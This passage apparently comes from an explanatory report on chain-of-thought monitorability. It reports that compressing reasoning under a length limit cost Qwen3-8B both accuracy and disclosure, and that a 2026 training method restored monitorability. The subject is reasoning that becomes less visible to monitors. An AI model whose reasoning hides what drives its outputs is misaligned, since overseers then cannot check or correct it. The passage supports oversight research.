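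Under that limit, Qwen3-8B therefore lost both accuracy and disclosure rather than trading one for the other. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the loss of disclosure depended on how much training had shortened a model's chains, not on their absolute length. Better training may recover some of the lost disclosure. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that rewards chains for retaining information about the model's output. The method substantially restored monitorability in models that had lost it through compression and improved it in models that had not.
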